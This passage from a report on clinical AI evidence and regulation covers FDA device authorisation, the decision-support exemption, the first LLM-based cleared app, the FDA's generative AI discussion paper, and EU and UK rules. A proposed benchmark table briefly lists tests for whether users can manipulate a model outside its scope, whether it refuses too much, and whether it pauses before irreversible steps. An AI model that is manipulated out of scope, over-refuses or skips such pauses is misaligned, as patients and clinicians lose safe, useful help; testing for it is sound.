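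The result is valuable to a screening programme short of radiologists even without a reduction in interval cancers, because it supports doing the same job with much less reading. It would take longer to establish whether fewer women die of breast cancer. The result also depends on the arrangement the trial tested, in which at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

### Evidence behind authorised devices

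Trials of this size are rare. Abulibdeh, Lunde and colleagues searched for evidence on the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025.

| Evidence found | Devices |
|---|---|
| A registered trial | 34 (2.5%) |
| A peer-reviewed publication from such a trial | 12 (0.9%) |
| An evaluation of outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission | 3 (0.2%) |

Four of the 34 trials used past data, and 28 had diagnostic accuracy or a similar surrogate measure as their main outcome. A quarter of the trials had fewer than 100 participants. Most of the devices are in radiology, where only three of 1,059 devices had a registered trial.

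The true numbers are probably somewhat higher, because the researchers found the trials mainly through links in the FDA's summaries, which would miss many that universities ran independently. None of the 34 was run entirely in one country outside the United States, so the count evidently leaves out the Swedish trial MASAI, even though the FDA has cleared Transpara, the software it tested.

Counts based on other documents also find little prospective testing:

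- *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* examined 717 radiology devices authorised by June 2024. Developers had tested 33 of them (5%) prospectively and 56 (8%) with a person using the device.
- *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found six randomised trials for 691 devices. Nearly half of the devices' summaries did not report a study design at all.
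- *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* cites a review of 903 devices in which 24% had no study of clinical performance, 8% of the studies were prospective and 2% were randomised.

The last of these papers also reports that manufacturers were 2.8 times as likely to recall devices that reached the market without clinical validation as devices that reached it with validation. The lack of validation may not be the whole cause, since the two groups could differ in other ways.

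Not every device needs a trial of patient outcomes. For software that measures bone length, a study comparing its measurements with those of experts may be enough. The case for a trial is much stronger when a device changes who gets treated, or when its benefit depends on how clinicians respond to it.

### When the model changes before the results appear

Developers can release a newer version of a model before the trial results for the older one are published. The Kenyan trial tested the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and its results appeared in June 2026. MASAI enrolled its last participant in December 2022, and its final results appeared in January 2026, about a year after a newer version of Transpara became available.

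In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of that update by running version 1.7, which MASAI had used, and version 2.1 on the same 117,709 stored mammography examinations from Norway. Both versions score each examination from 1 to 10.

| Share given the highest score, 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
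|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Interval cancers | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| False positives by radiologists | 25.2% | 31.4% |
| All examinations | 10.1% | 10.7% |

The new version was better overall, with an AUROC of 0.928 against 0.908 for the old one. It gave the top score to more of the cancers that radiologists had found anyway, but not to more of the interval cancers, which they had missed. Of the 200 women with interval cancers, 23 moved up to the top score and 24 moved down from it. In a programme where two radiologists read high-scoring exams, the update would change which women get a second reader and slightly increase the workload.

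A hospital can quickly run the old and new versions on the same stored cases to check whether the trial's results are likely to hold for the new version, but this does not measure how radiologists would respond to the new scores. The comparison is harder for language models, because a new version may give different advice in different words, and clinicians may find it more or less persuasive.

Better reporting helps with part of the problem. Researchers who follow TRIPOD-LLM report the model's name, version and last training date, so readers can tell whether a result concerns the product they are using. Gallifant and colleagues update the guideline regularly to keep up with the technology. Agweyu and colleagues suggest treating their result as a "temporal benchmark", a record of what one model achieved at one time, and they expect newer models to do better. That expectation is reasonable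 for the quality of advice but less certain for patients' outcomes, which also depend on how clinicians use the advice.

A hospital could decide in advance how much new evidence each update requires. An update that leaves nearly all outputs unchanged might need only a test on stored cases and a period of running without showing clinicians its output, while one that changes the advice substantially would need a new comparison in patients. Giving the update to a randomly chosen half of clinicians first would provide that comparison at little extra cost. This is most practical where outcomes appear quickly. The Kenyan researchers enrolled their 9,691 patients in 12 weeks and followed each for 14 days, so most of the delay came afterwards, in analysis and publication. Interval cancers take up to two years to appear, so a screening programme will usually have to judge a new version on indirect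 evidence.

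## What United States law requires

Whether a developer needs any of this evidence before selling software in the United States depends first on whether the software is a medical device. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), federal law treats AI as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, while the FDA does not typically regulate AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling or billing. The same language model can therefore fall under FDA regulation when one company sells it as a tool for choosing antibiotics but not when another sells it as a general assistant.

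### The exemption for decision support

In December 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which took some decision support out of the definition of a device. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It is not for acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
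2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support health professionals, or give them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

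The FDA's nonbinding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The FDA issued it on January 6 to replace a 2022 version and corrected it on January 29.

The first criterion rules out software that analyses scans, which makes up most of the FDA's list of AI devices. Measurement frequency also matters. One blood glucose result is medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, so software that analyses it is a device. The FDA also treats software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings as a device.

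The fourth criterion matters most for interpretability. To meet it, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give the clinician:

- the intended use, users and patients;
- the inputs that the software needs, and how good the data must be;
- a plain-language account of how developers built and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results;
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected inputs.

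Most of this is transparency, since it concerns the system as a whole. But the FDA also wants the clinician to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, however complex or proprietary the software is. In one example from the guidance, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram is a device partly because the clinician can't see "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". Another program, which ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies, is a device because it neither provides the full studies nor identifies the ones that best match the patient.

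This test is hard to apply to language models, because the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its answer. The FDA mentions AI techniques only in passing. It does not address whether links to sources are enough to meet the test, or whether a plausible explanation would count as the "basis" of a recommendation if it does not reflect how the model produced that recommendation.

### What the January 2026 guidance changed

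The largest change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022, the FDA read the third criterion as requiring a list of options, partly because the statute refers to "recommendations" in the plural. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that this reading seemed to require developers to offer alternatives even when only one treatment was appropriate. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives one recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

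This policy is weaker than an exemption. The FDA still reads the statute as it did before, so the software remains a device, and the agency could enforce the requirements later. The FDA also has not explained how a developer should establish that only one option is appropriate.

The 2022 guidance excluded software for time-critical decisions under the third criterion, and critics objected that the statute contains no such limit. In a second change, the FDA has moved the limit to the fourth criterion, on the grounds that a clinician in a hurry can't independently review the basis for a recommendation. Such software is still excluded, so a sepsis alarm is a device even if it uses only ordinary chart data. The enforcement policy can cover software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke, but not software that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. Covington points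 out that the FDA still has not defined "time-critical".

The FDA bases this limit on automation bias, arguing that urgency makes clinicians more likely to follow wrong advice or to do nothing because no alert appeared. That is a good reason to regulate urgent tools, but the experiments described earlier found the same bias without an emergency, even when physicians could read the supporting passages. The fourth criterion depends on whether the software is meant to enable a review, not on whether clinicians do one or do it well. The FDA says only that some developers may need to test usability.

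On January 7, 2026, the agency also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software as a medical device, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*.

### Applying the criteria to the antibiotic case

A clinician might use a commercial prescribing assistant for the woman on warfarin whose kidneys are failing. The assistant could plausibly be exempt from regulation as a medical device, but small changes would make it a device.

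| Criterion | Design that could be exempt | Change that would make it a device |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inputs | Uses her age, drug list and latest kidney test | Also analyses spectroscopy data to identify the infection |
| 2. Information | Relies on her record, drug labels and published guidelines | Relies on sources that nobody can verify |
| 3. User and output | Gives a clinician suitable drugs to consider | Gives the advice to the patient |
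| 4. Review | Shows its sources, her kidney result and the fact that her allergies are unknown, and describes how developers validated it | Shows only a drug and a dose |

If the assistant names only cefalexin, it fails the third criterion as the FDA reads it, but the enforcement policy may apply. The agency's examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

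The policy depends on the patient, but a company sells one product for all patients. Cefalexin may be the only sensible choice for this woman, while a healthy 30-year-old with the same infection could take any of several drugs. To stay within the policy, the assistant could recommend a single drug for the woman but would have to offer options for the 30-year-old. If it wrongly recommended only nitrofurantoin for the woman, whose kidneys are failing, the recommendation would not be clinically appropriate and the policy would not cover it. But the FDA would not have tested the assistant for this error before the company sold it.

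Whether software is a device also depends on how urgent the decision is. A clinician usually has time to look up a drug for a bladder infection. If the infection had spread to the woman's blood and she needed treatment within the hour, software for that decision would be a device.

### Routes to market

The FDA puts devices in Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) or Class III (high), and exempts many low-risk devices from review before sale. The rest need authorisation through one of three main routes, depending on their risk and on which devices are already for sale.

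| Route | When it applies | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A comparable device, called a predicate, is already legally on the market | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the predicate |
| De Novo classification | There is no predicate, and the risk is low or moderate | The FDA's controls for that type of device give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective |
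| Premarket approval | The risk is high | Scientific evidence, usually including clinical studies, gives reasonable assurance that this device is safe and effective |

Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires substantial equivalence to an earlier device (the predicate). The new device must have the same intended use as its predicate, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions. A developer can often show this with stored cases or laboratory tests, which helps explain why so few authorised devices have been tested in a trial. A De Novo device can serve as a predicate for later ones, so the evidence the FDA accepts for the first product of a new type influences what its competitors must provide.

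Software changes more often than most devices, and a significant change normally requires a new submission to the FDA. A developer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and the tests each must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the developer can make those changes without a new submission. The FDA accepted the first such plans in 2020, years before Congress gave it explicit authority, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

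### UpDoc

On December 23, 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. This was the first clearance of a device with a language-model function. The company announced it in June 2026 and, according to McGuireWoods, describes UpDoc as the first medical device software to use patient-facing large language models.

Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that the language model handles the conversation with the patient, while a locked algorithm calculates the insulin dose. A clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rules for adjustment. The patient reports glucose readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text.

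The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc names an older insulin-management product, the d-Nav System, as the predicate. The entry for clinical studies is "Not applicable". The company instead submitted software documentation and usability studies in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks.

This design keeps hallucinations out of the dose calculation, but they can still occur before and after it. If a patient says that her glucose is 118 and the software records 180, the algorithm will calculate a dose for 180. The model could also explain a correct instruction badly. The decision summary gives no error rates for the conversation and never mentions a language model, referring only to a "Conversation Service".

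UpDoc's change plan covers five categories:

- default values and clinical definitions;
- references to insulin products;
- new dosing features, such as adjustments for meals;
- the user interface, including new languages;
- new ways of entering data.

Every change must pass all automated tests and keep the dosing logic deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same dose. None of the five categories covers replacing the language model.

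The clearance seems to contradict the health department's statement that the FDA had yet to authorise any generative AI device, but the statement can still be right if the agency doesn't count a device as generative AI when its medical function follows fixed rules.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

UpDoc's approach does not work for a system that writes its own clinical advice. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions about regulating such systems. The paper is neither guidance nor proposed policy. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA web page that introduces it, states that the paper does not address whether the agency has the legal power to adopt these ideas. A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the responses would inform future guidance. That guidance may take years. The FDA's 2019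 discussion paper on AI led to an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance documents came later.

The paper suggests rating each function on two axes. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) sets out the details. The first axis is how independently the software acts, in four steps:

1. It gives information without directing anyone, such as a cardiovascular risk score.
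2. It directs someone towards an action, such as going to an emergency department.
3. It acts under a clinician's supervision.
4. It acts alone.

The second axis is how much harm a wrong output could cause if someone relies on it. Advice about a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care ranks high, even though both are only information. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an answer does not make it less directive. The antibiotic assistant would probably be on the second step, and a wrong output could seriously harm a patient on warfarin.

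According to Covington, this scheme does not settle whether a function is a device, how much evidence each position on the grid requires, or how the grid relates to Classes I to III.

### Testing competence

In the paper, the FDA suggests testing a language model on a range of competences before sale, as medicine does with doctors, because nobody can test it on every possible question. The tests would apply to the finished product as users will encounter it, not to the underlying model alone. The paper lists ten benchmark elements, from which the FDA and developers would choose according to the product's use and risk.

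| Element | Examples of what testers would check |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Whether it escalates too late, too little or too often |
| Staying within scope | Whether users can manipulate it into other tasks, and whether it refuses too much |
| Calibration, uncertainty and deferral | Whether it sounds confident about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
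| Gathering and analysing information | Follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too soon |
| Working with numbers | Unit conversions, doses adjusted for weight or kidney function |
| Communication | Clear language, pressure on the user, automation bias |
| Robustness, reliability and reproducibility | Repeated runs, rewording, the order of inputs, long conversations |
| Performance in subgroups | Demographic groups, dialects, accents, literacy |
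| Agentic competence | Noticing errors in its tools, pausing for a person before irreversible steps |

This list covers much more than the accuracy ratings that many studies report as reliability. It includes calibration, consistency, robustness and both errors that could harm the woman on warfarin: a missed interaction and an unadjusted dose. Hallucination and interpretability are not separate elements. A fabricated fact could count as a failure of clinical knowledge or of calibration, depending on how testers defined it.

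How testers score the answers matters as much as the list. The FDA suggests that whoever judges the answers should be independent of both the device company and the model's developer, even when the judge is itself a language model. An independent judge can still be inaccurate, as the tests of hallucination detectors showed, so someone would also have to check a sample of its verdicts.

Because benchmarks may not predict performance in practice, the paper adds five forms of clinical confirmation, from least to most rigorous: tests on past patient data, silent running, consultations with actors playing patients, clinicians' judgements of real cases, and prospective studies, which may be randomised. These largely match the stages of evidence in the previous section, and not every product would need a prospective study. Where a question has no single right answer, the standard could be the consensus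 of a panel or the performance of a median clinician. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, considers the methods reasonable and expects the main difficulty to be sample size. She also objects that the paper doesn't explain how a developer should first specify what a system with variable outputs has to do, which is necessary for deriving a pass mark.

### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after

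The paper suggests that the FDA might accept more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks before it goes on sale if the company monitors it more closely afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and looking for drift.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance and had lobbied for this trade between studies before sale and monitoring afterward, argues that it would produce more evidence at lower cost. A study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring covers the versions and patients in actual use. This is an advantage when a model may be obsolete before its trial results appear. Monitoring could also catch changes that another company makes to the underlying model, which the device maker may not control.

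But monitoring finds an error only after users have received it, and sampling can be slow to find it. Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers a month, one in 1,000 is harmful, and clinicians review 100 answers a month. On average, they will need ten months to find the first harmful answer, and by then users will have received about 100 harmful answers. Reviewing more answers shortens the delay but raises the cost. The trade is therefore easier to defend for low-risk functions than for advice about anticoagulants. Lenz adds that the FDA has endorsed a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

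### Responses to the paper

The comment period closed on October 19, 2026, after more than 500 submissions, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Much of the disagreement is about who should have to check these systems.

Groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be held accountable for generative AI devices because, they argue, the companies that make the tools are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This is a reasonable response to the evidence on automation bias, but it is hard to reconcile with the decision-support exemption, which relies on the clinician's own review. The AMA has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation. The American Hospital Association had already asked for something similar in late 2025, in response to an earlier FDA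 request. 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the association wanted monitoring to focus on higher-risk devices and warned that rural and safety-net hospitals lack resources.

Business groups are more concerned about new categories. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) represents the views of members that include device makers, model developers and health systems. It supports using the two axes to manage risk and decide how much evidence to expect, but not as a new classification system. It argues that sharp boundaries would lead companies to design products around the categories instead of the risks. The Chamber also prefers tests of specific tasks to claims of general "competency", which could imply that a system has human-like ability. The objection to "competency"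 claims has merit, since good results on ten elements would not show that a system can safely choose an antibiotic for someone with failing kidneys.

After an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, the device industry group AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated regulatory routes for generative AI (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

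*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients also commented. The dispute that affects them most directly is over whether software for patients should count as riskier than software for clinicians. The FDA's paper suggests that it may, because patients often can't check an answer. The Chamber opposes presuming this and would look at what happens between the output and the treatment. In its view, an app that prepares questions for a later appointment is much safer than one that tells a patient to change a dose today. Both positions could lead to the same result in these two cases, but they differ over who has to prove that a patient-facing tool is safe enough.

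### Disclosure about predictive tools

The US health department runs a certification programme for electronic record software. Its HTI-1 rule, finalised in December 2023, requires developers of certified software to give hospitals and other users specified information about the predictive tools they supply with it. This requirement has applied since January 2025. The information includes a tool's intended use, uses to avoid, training data, measures of fairness, external validation and plans for updates.

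The rule applies whether or not the FDA considers the tool a device, so it can cover software that the agency never reviews. It requires transparency but sets no minimum for performance, so a vendor that has not validated a model externally can comply by disclosing this. Even so, the rule gives a hospital a reason to ask for a local test before turning on a sepsis alarm.

In December 2025, the department proposed removing these disclosure requirements as part of a wider reduction in its certification rules. A hospital should therefore confirm that the requirements still apply before relying on them. It can also write them into its vendor contract, which would protect it even if the rule changes.

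### Utah's prescribing pilots

States regulate who may prescribe drugs, and Utah has begun to let software do it. Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes two pilots. In the older one, a company's AI renews nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. In the other, which according to the same report began on October 5, 2026, an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The report gives these stages of physician review for the acne pilot:

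| Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the decisions afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

The AI would have the highest level of independence on the FDA's two axes, but its consequences would be fairly limited because it can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Utah can relax its own prescribing rules, but it cannot change the federal definition of a device, which the FDA says includes software that makes treatment recommendations to patients.

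Under the staged approach, the state accepts some uncertainty and reduces it through monitoring, much like the tradeoff in the FDA's paper. By the rule of three, 100 prescriptions without a harmful error would still be compatible with a true rate as high as 3%, and 500 with a rate as high as 0.6%. That may be acceptable for acne creams, but it would not be for drugs that interact with warfarin. Henry's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* quotes an opinion piece in which the AMA's John Whyte argued that physicians must be able to trust that such systems have been rigorously evaluated before they are used in patient care. The first stage provides some of that evaluation, but only if the physician reviews each case independently. A physician who has approved 90 sound prescriptions in a row may be less likely to notice a mistake in the next.

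## What European Union and United Kingdom law requires

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which took effect in May 2021, covers any software that its maker intends for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, prediction or treatment. This includes software that lets a clinician review the basis for its recommendations, a feature that can exempt software from device law in the United States. A general-purpose chatbot can stay outside the rules if its maker claims no medical purpose, even if doctors ask it about drugs.

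In *Snitem*, a 2017 case about prescribing software, the EU's Court of Justice held that a program is a medical device if it uses a patient's own data to detect contraindications, drug interactions or excessive doses. The court applied the law that preceded the MDR, but the MDR's definition is at least as broad. In the running example, an assistant that checks antibiotics against the woman's warfarin and kidney test does the same job, so it would be a device even if it showed its sources clearly.

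### How the MDR classifies software

The MDR puts devices in four classes, from I (low risk) to III (high risk). The class determines whether a notified body must review the device before sale. Notified bodies are independent organisations, mostly private companies, that EU countries designate to assess products. There are 51 for medical devices, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The MDR's Rule 11 sets the class of most software.

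| Class | Software it covers | What the notified body reviews |
|---|---|---|
| III | Informs decisions that could cause death or irreversible harm | The company's quality system and the technical file of every device |
| IIb | Informs decisions that could cause serious harm or lead to surgery, or monitors vital signs where a change could mean immediate danger | The quality system and the file of at least one device from each group of similar devices |
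| IIa | Informs other decisions about diagnosis or treatment, or monitors other body processes | The quality system and the file of at least one device from each broader category |
| I | All other software | Usually nothing, because the maker declares conformity itself |

A literal reading of Rule 11 could put the antibiotic assistant in class III, since the wrong drug could cause a fatal bleed. EU guidance softens the rule by making the class also depend on how serious the patient's condition is and how far the software's output determines the decision, so a tool that suggests drugs for bladder infections would probably be in class IIa or IIb. A notified body would be involved in any of these classes, whereas the same product might reach US clinicians without any review.

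Some software on sale before the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) took effect can stay on the market under the older rules until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on its class. Hospitals that build a tool for their own patients are exempt from most of the MDR if no product on the market meets the need equally well.

### What clinical evaluation involves

Every maker has to carry out a clinical evaluation, which means collecting and assessing clinical data to show that the device is safe, performs as intended and benefits patients. The maker must keep it up to date while the device is on sale. EU guidance divides the evaluation of software into three questions:

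1. Is there an established link between the software's output and the patient's condition or treatment?
2. Does the software process its inputs correctly and consistently?
3. Does the output achieve its purpose for the intended patients and users?

For the antibiotic assistant, published guidelines and drug labels could answer the first question. Answering the second would require testing whether the assistant reads kidney results correctly and gives the same dose in repeated runs. The third is the hardest to answer because it concerns whether clinicians who use the assistant choose suitable drugs.

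Clinical data can come from the company's own studies, from published research or from an equivalent device. Only class III and implantable devices normally need a clinical investigation in patients, and some of these are exempt. A risk model in class IIa can therefore reach the market based on a study of past records. EU law requires clinical evidence more consistently than US law does, but it does not generally require a randomised trial.

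The MDR also requires software to be designed for "repeatability, reliability and performance" in line with its intended use. This requirement is awkward to apply to language models because their answers vary. A maker could argue that only the substance of the advice has to be repeatable, but it would have to show that the drug and dose stay the same when the wording changes. For devices that patients use themselves, the maker must, where appropriate, provide a way to warn them that a result is invalid. This is the closest the MDR comes to requiring a hallucination detector, though the provision was not written with language models in mind.

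### The AI Act's duties

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, adds rules for AI in many kinds of product. An AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by one of the laws in the Act's Annex I and must be assessed by an outside body. Annex I includes the MDR, so AI devices in class IIa or above are generally high-risk and most of those in class I are not. Annex III lists uses, such as the triage of emergency patients, that are high-risk whatever the device class.

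The main duties, set out in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, fall on the provider, usually the company that makes the device. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text with this year's changes marked.

| Duty | What the provider must do | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Look for foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, and test it against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand | Reliability |
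| Data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data that suit the place and patients the system is meant for | Reliability, especially under distribution shift |
| Transparency and instructions | Enable users to interpret the output, and disclose accuracy, known limits and, where appropriate, results for particular groups | Transparency and interpretability |
| Human oversight | Enable a person to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stay aware of automation bias | Interpretability |
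| Accuracy and robustness | Achieve an appropriate level of both, keep performance consistent and state the accuracy measures in the instructions | Reliability |

The provider must also build in automatic logging, which helps investigators reconstruct how an error happened. Hospitals are "deployers" under the Act, meaning organisations or professionals that use a system. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

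The data duty addresses a weakness of clinical AI. For example, a company that trained a sepsis model in one health system would have to consider whether the training records represent the hospitals it intends to sell to. But the duty concerns the intended setting in general, so it does not replace testing at each hospital.

The requirement that users can interpret the output has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, a clinician must know what the output means. The instructions for the Epic sepsis model, for example, would have to make clear that a score of 60 is not a 60% risk. On the strong reading, the clinician must also be able to find out why a particular patient scored 60. The text better supports the weak reading, because the instructions have to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", which would make little sense if every system needed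 that ability.

The oversight duty names automation bias and requires a design that enables people to remain aware of it. But the trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggests that awareness may not be enough. A provider that took the duty seriously would test whether users catch planted errors, though the Act does not expressly require this.

### What the Act does not demand

These duties do not prescribe a method of explanation, such as heat maps or SHAP, or require explanations to be faithful. The Act also sets no minimum accuracy and does not require a hallucination detector or a randomised trial. A provider could use a detector to control a risk it has identified, but it would need evidence that the detector works on the material it is intended for.

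This flexibility is sensible in one respect, because a law that required heat maps in 2024 would have forced companies to supply explanations that often fail tests of usefulness. However, words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently" are hard to apply without technical standards. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers, but most of the standards were still unfinished in October 2026.

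These provisions give patients few direct rights. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk AI, but only for the uses listed in Annex III. A patient triaged with AI in an emergency department might be able to invoke this right. The woman on warfarin could not, unless her case also fell under Annex III. Data protection law or national medical law might give her other rights to information.

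### When the duties apply

The duties for AI in medical devices were due to apply from August 2, 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by a year, mainly because the standards and the national authorities were late. It entered into force on July 27, 2026.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| August 1, 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the Act's duties with existing product rules |
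| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which duties can be limited because product law already gives equal protection |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties begin for the uses listed in Annex III |
| January 28, 2028 | Deadline for existing notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties begin for AI in medical devices and other products covered by Annex I |
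| August 2, 2030 | Systems intended for public authorities must comply even if they were already in use |

A device already on the market in August 2028 does not have to comply until its design changes significantly. The first unit sold counts for the whole model, so a company that launches a sepsis alarm in July 2028 can keep selling identical copies to new hospitals. The exception for public authorities might cover some public hospitals, but the regulation does not specify which ones. The rule protects hospitals from losing software they depend on. It also gives companies a reason to launch early and to put off replacing an outdated model, since the product would have to comply after a major update.

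The regulation also weakened a duty that already applied. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, and are explicitly not required to guarantee any particular level.

### The proposal to remove medical devices from most of the Act

These duties may never apply directly to medical devices. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving the MDR, and the parallel regulation on laboratory tests, from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B. Only the Act's articles on classification, real-world testing, amendments to other laws and reviews of the Act apply to high-risk products in Section B. AI devices would still be classified as high-risk, but their makers would have no direct duties under the Act on data, instructions or oversight.

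Supporters of the move argue that companies would otherwise face two sets of rules for one product. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. Under the MDR, the software's maker must already demonstrate clinical validity and monitor the product after release. The trade association argues that a separate procedure for the AI part would add no meaningful safety check, because the risk to the patient cannot be separated from the device. The Commission also warns that overlapping requirements could stifle innovation.

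The objection to a separate procedure has weakened somewhat since July. Under the amended Act, the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the device assessment, and companies can add AI risks to their existing quality systems. The Commission can also limit the Act's duties where device law already imposes matching ones. Some extra cost remains because companies must produce more documentation and notified bodies need AI expertise.

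Opponents argue that patients would lose protection. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) describes devices that keep the high-risk label without meaningful high-risk obligations, and argues that copying the requirements into device law would not close the gap. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), the TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warned in September against a "sector exit" for medical devices. Both sides have interests at stake, since MedTech Europe represents manufacturers and the TÜV-Verband's members earn money from testing.

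How much protection patients would lose depends on what replaces the duties. The July regulation moved machinery to Section B but obliges the Commission to write corresponding AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by August 2, 2028. The device proposal sets no deadline and only allows the Commission to add AI requirements "where needed", taking the Act's requirements into account. The MDR already covers clinical evidence and general reliability, so the biggest losses would be the specific rules on representative data, interpreting outputs and automation bias. The move would mostly reduce paperwork if binding requirements replaced these rules, but otherwise it would remove the only EU rules written for several of the failures already seen in clinical AI.

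Other parts of the proposal would loosen the MDR itself:

- Some software would move to a lower risk class. Any that fell to class I would generally no longer be high-risk under the AI Act, even if devices stayed in Section A.
- Notified bodies would review fewer technical files for medium-risk devices.
- Companies could rely on a wider range of clinical data, including published studies that have not been peer-reviewed.
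- A company and its notified body could agree on a plan for future changes, as companies can with the FDA.

The Commission estimates that its simplification measures would save more than €3 billion a year. It did not carry out a formal impact assessment, which it considered neither necessary nor appropriate because the changes were urgent and targeted.

Parliament had already tried to move medical devices to Section B in its March 2026 amendments to the Digital Omnibus, as IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI* describes, but the final regulation moved only machinery. The device reform then became the main place to settle the question, as Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) had predicted.

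Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on December 3, 2026. Its version largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026) reports that national health ministers agreed on the Council's position on December 8. In *Medizinprodukte*, the TÜV-Verband criticised exemptions from the AI Act after the committee vote and lower AI safety requirements after the ministers' agreement, which suggests that neither position keeps the Act's duties in full. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a single text, and until it becomes law, medical devices remain in Section A and the 2028 date stands.

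### The United Kingdom

Great Britain regulates devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on the EU rules that the MDR replaced. Northern Ireland follows the MDR. Much software that would be in class IIa or higher in the EU is in class I under the British rules, so its maker can register it and declare conformity without outside review. The EU's AI Act does not apply in Great Britain, although British companies that sell in the EU must comply with it.

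The draft amendments of 2026 are part of a longer effort to update Britain's medical device rules. In 2022, the government announced that it would put more medical software into higher risk classes, which would require review by an approved body, the British equivalent of a notified body. In 2025, it also backed a shorter route to market for certain devices that regulators in Australia, Canada or the United States have already authorised. This route would make Britain rely more on evidence that other regulators accepted, and British hospitals would still need local tests.

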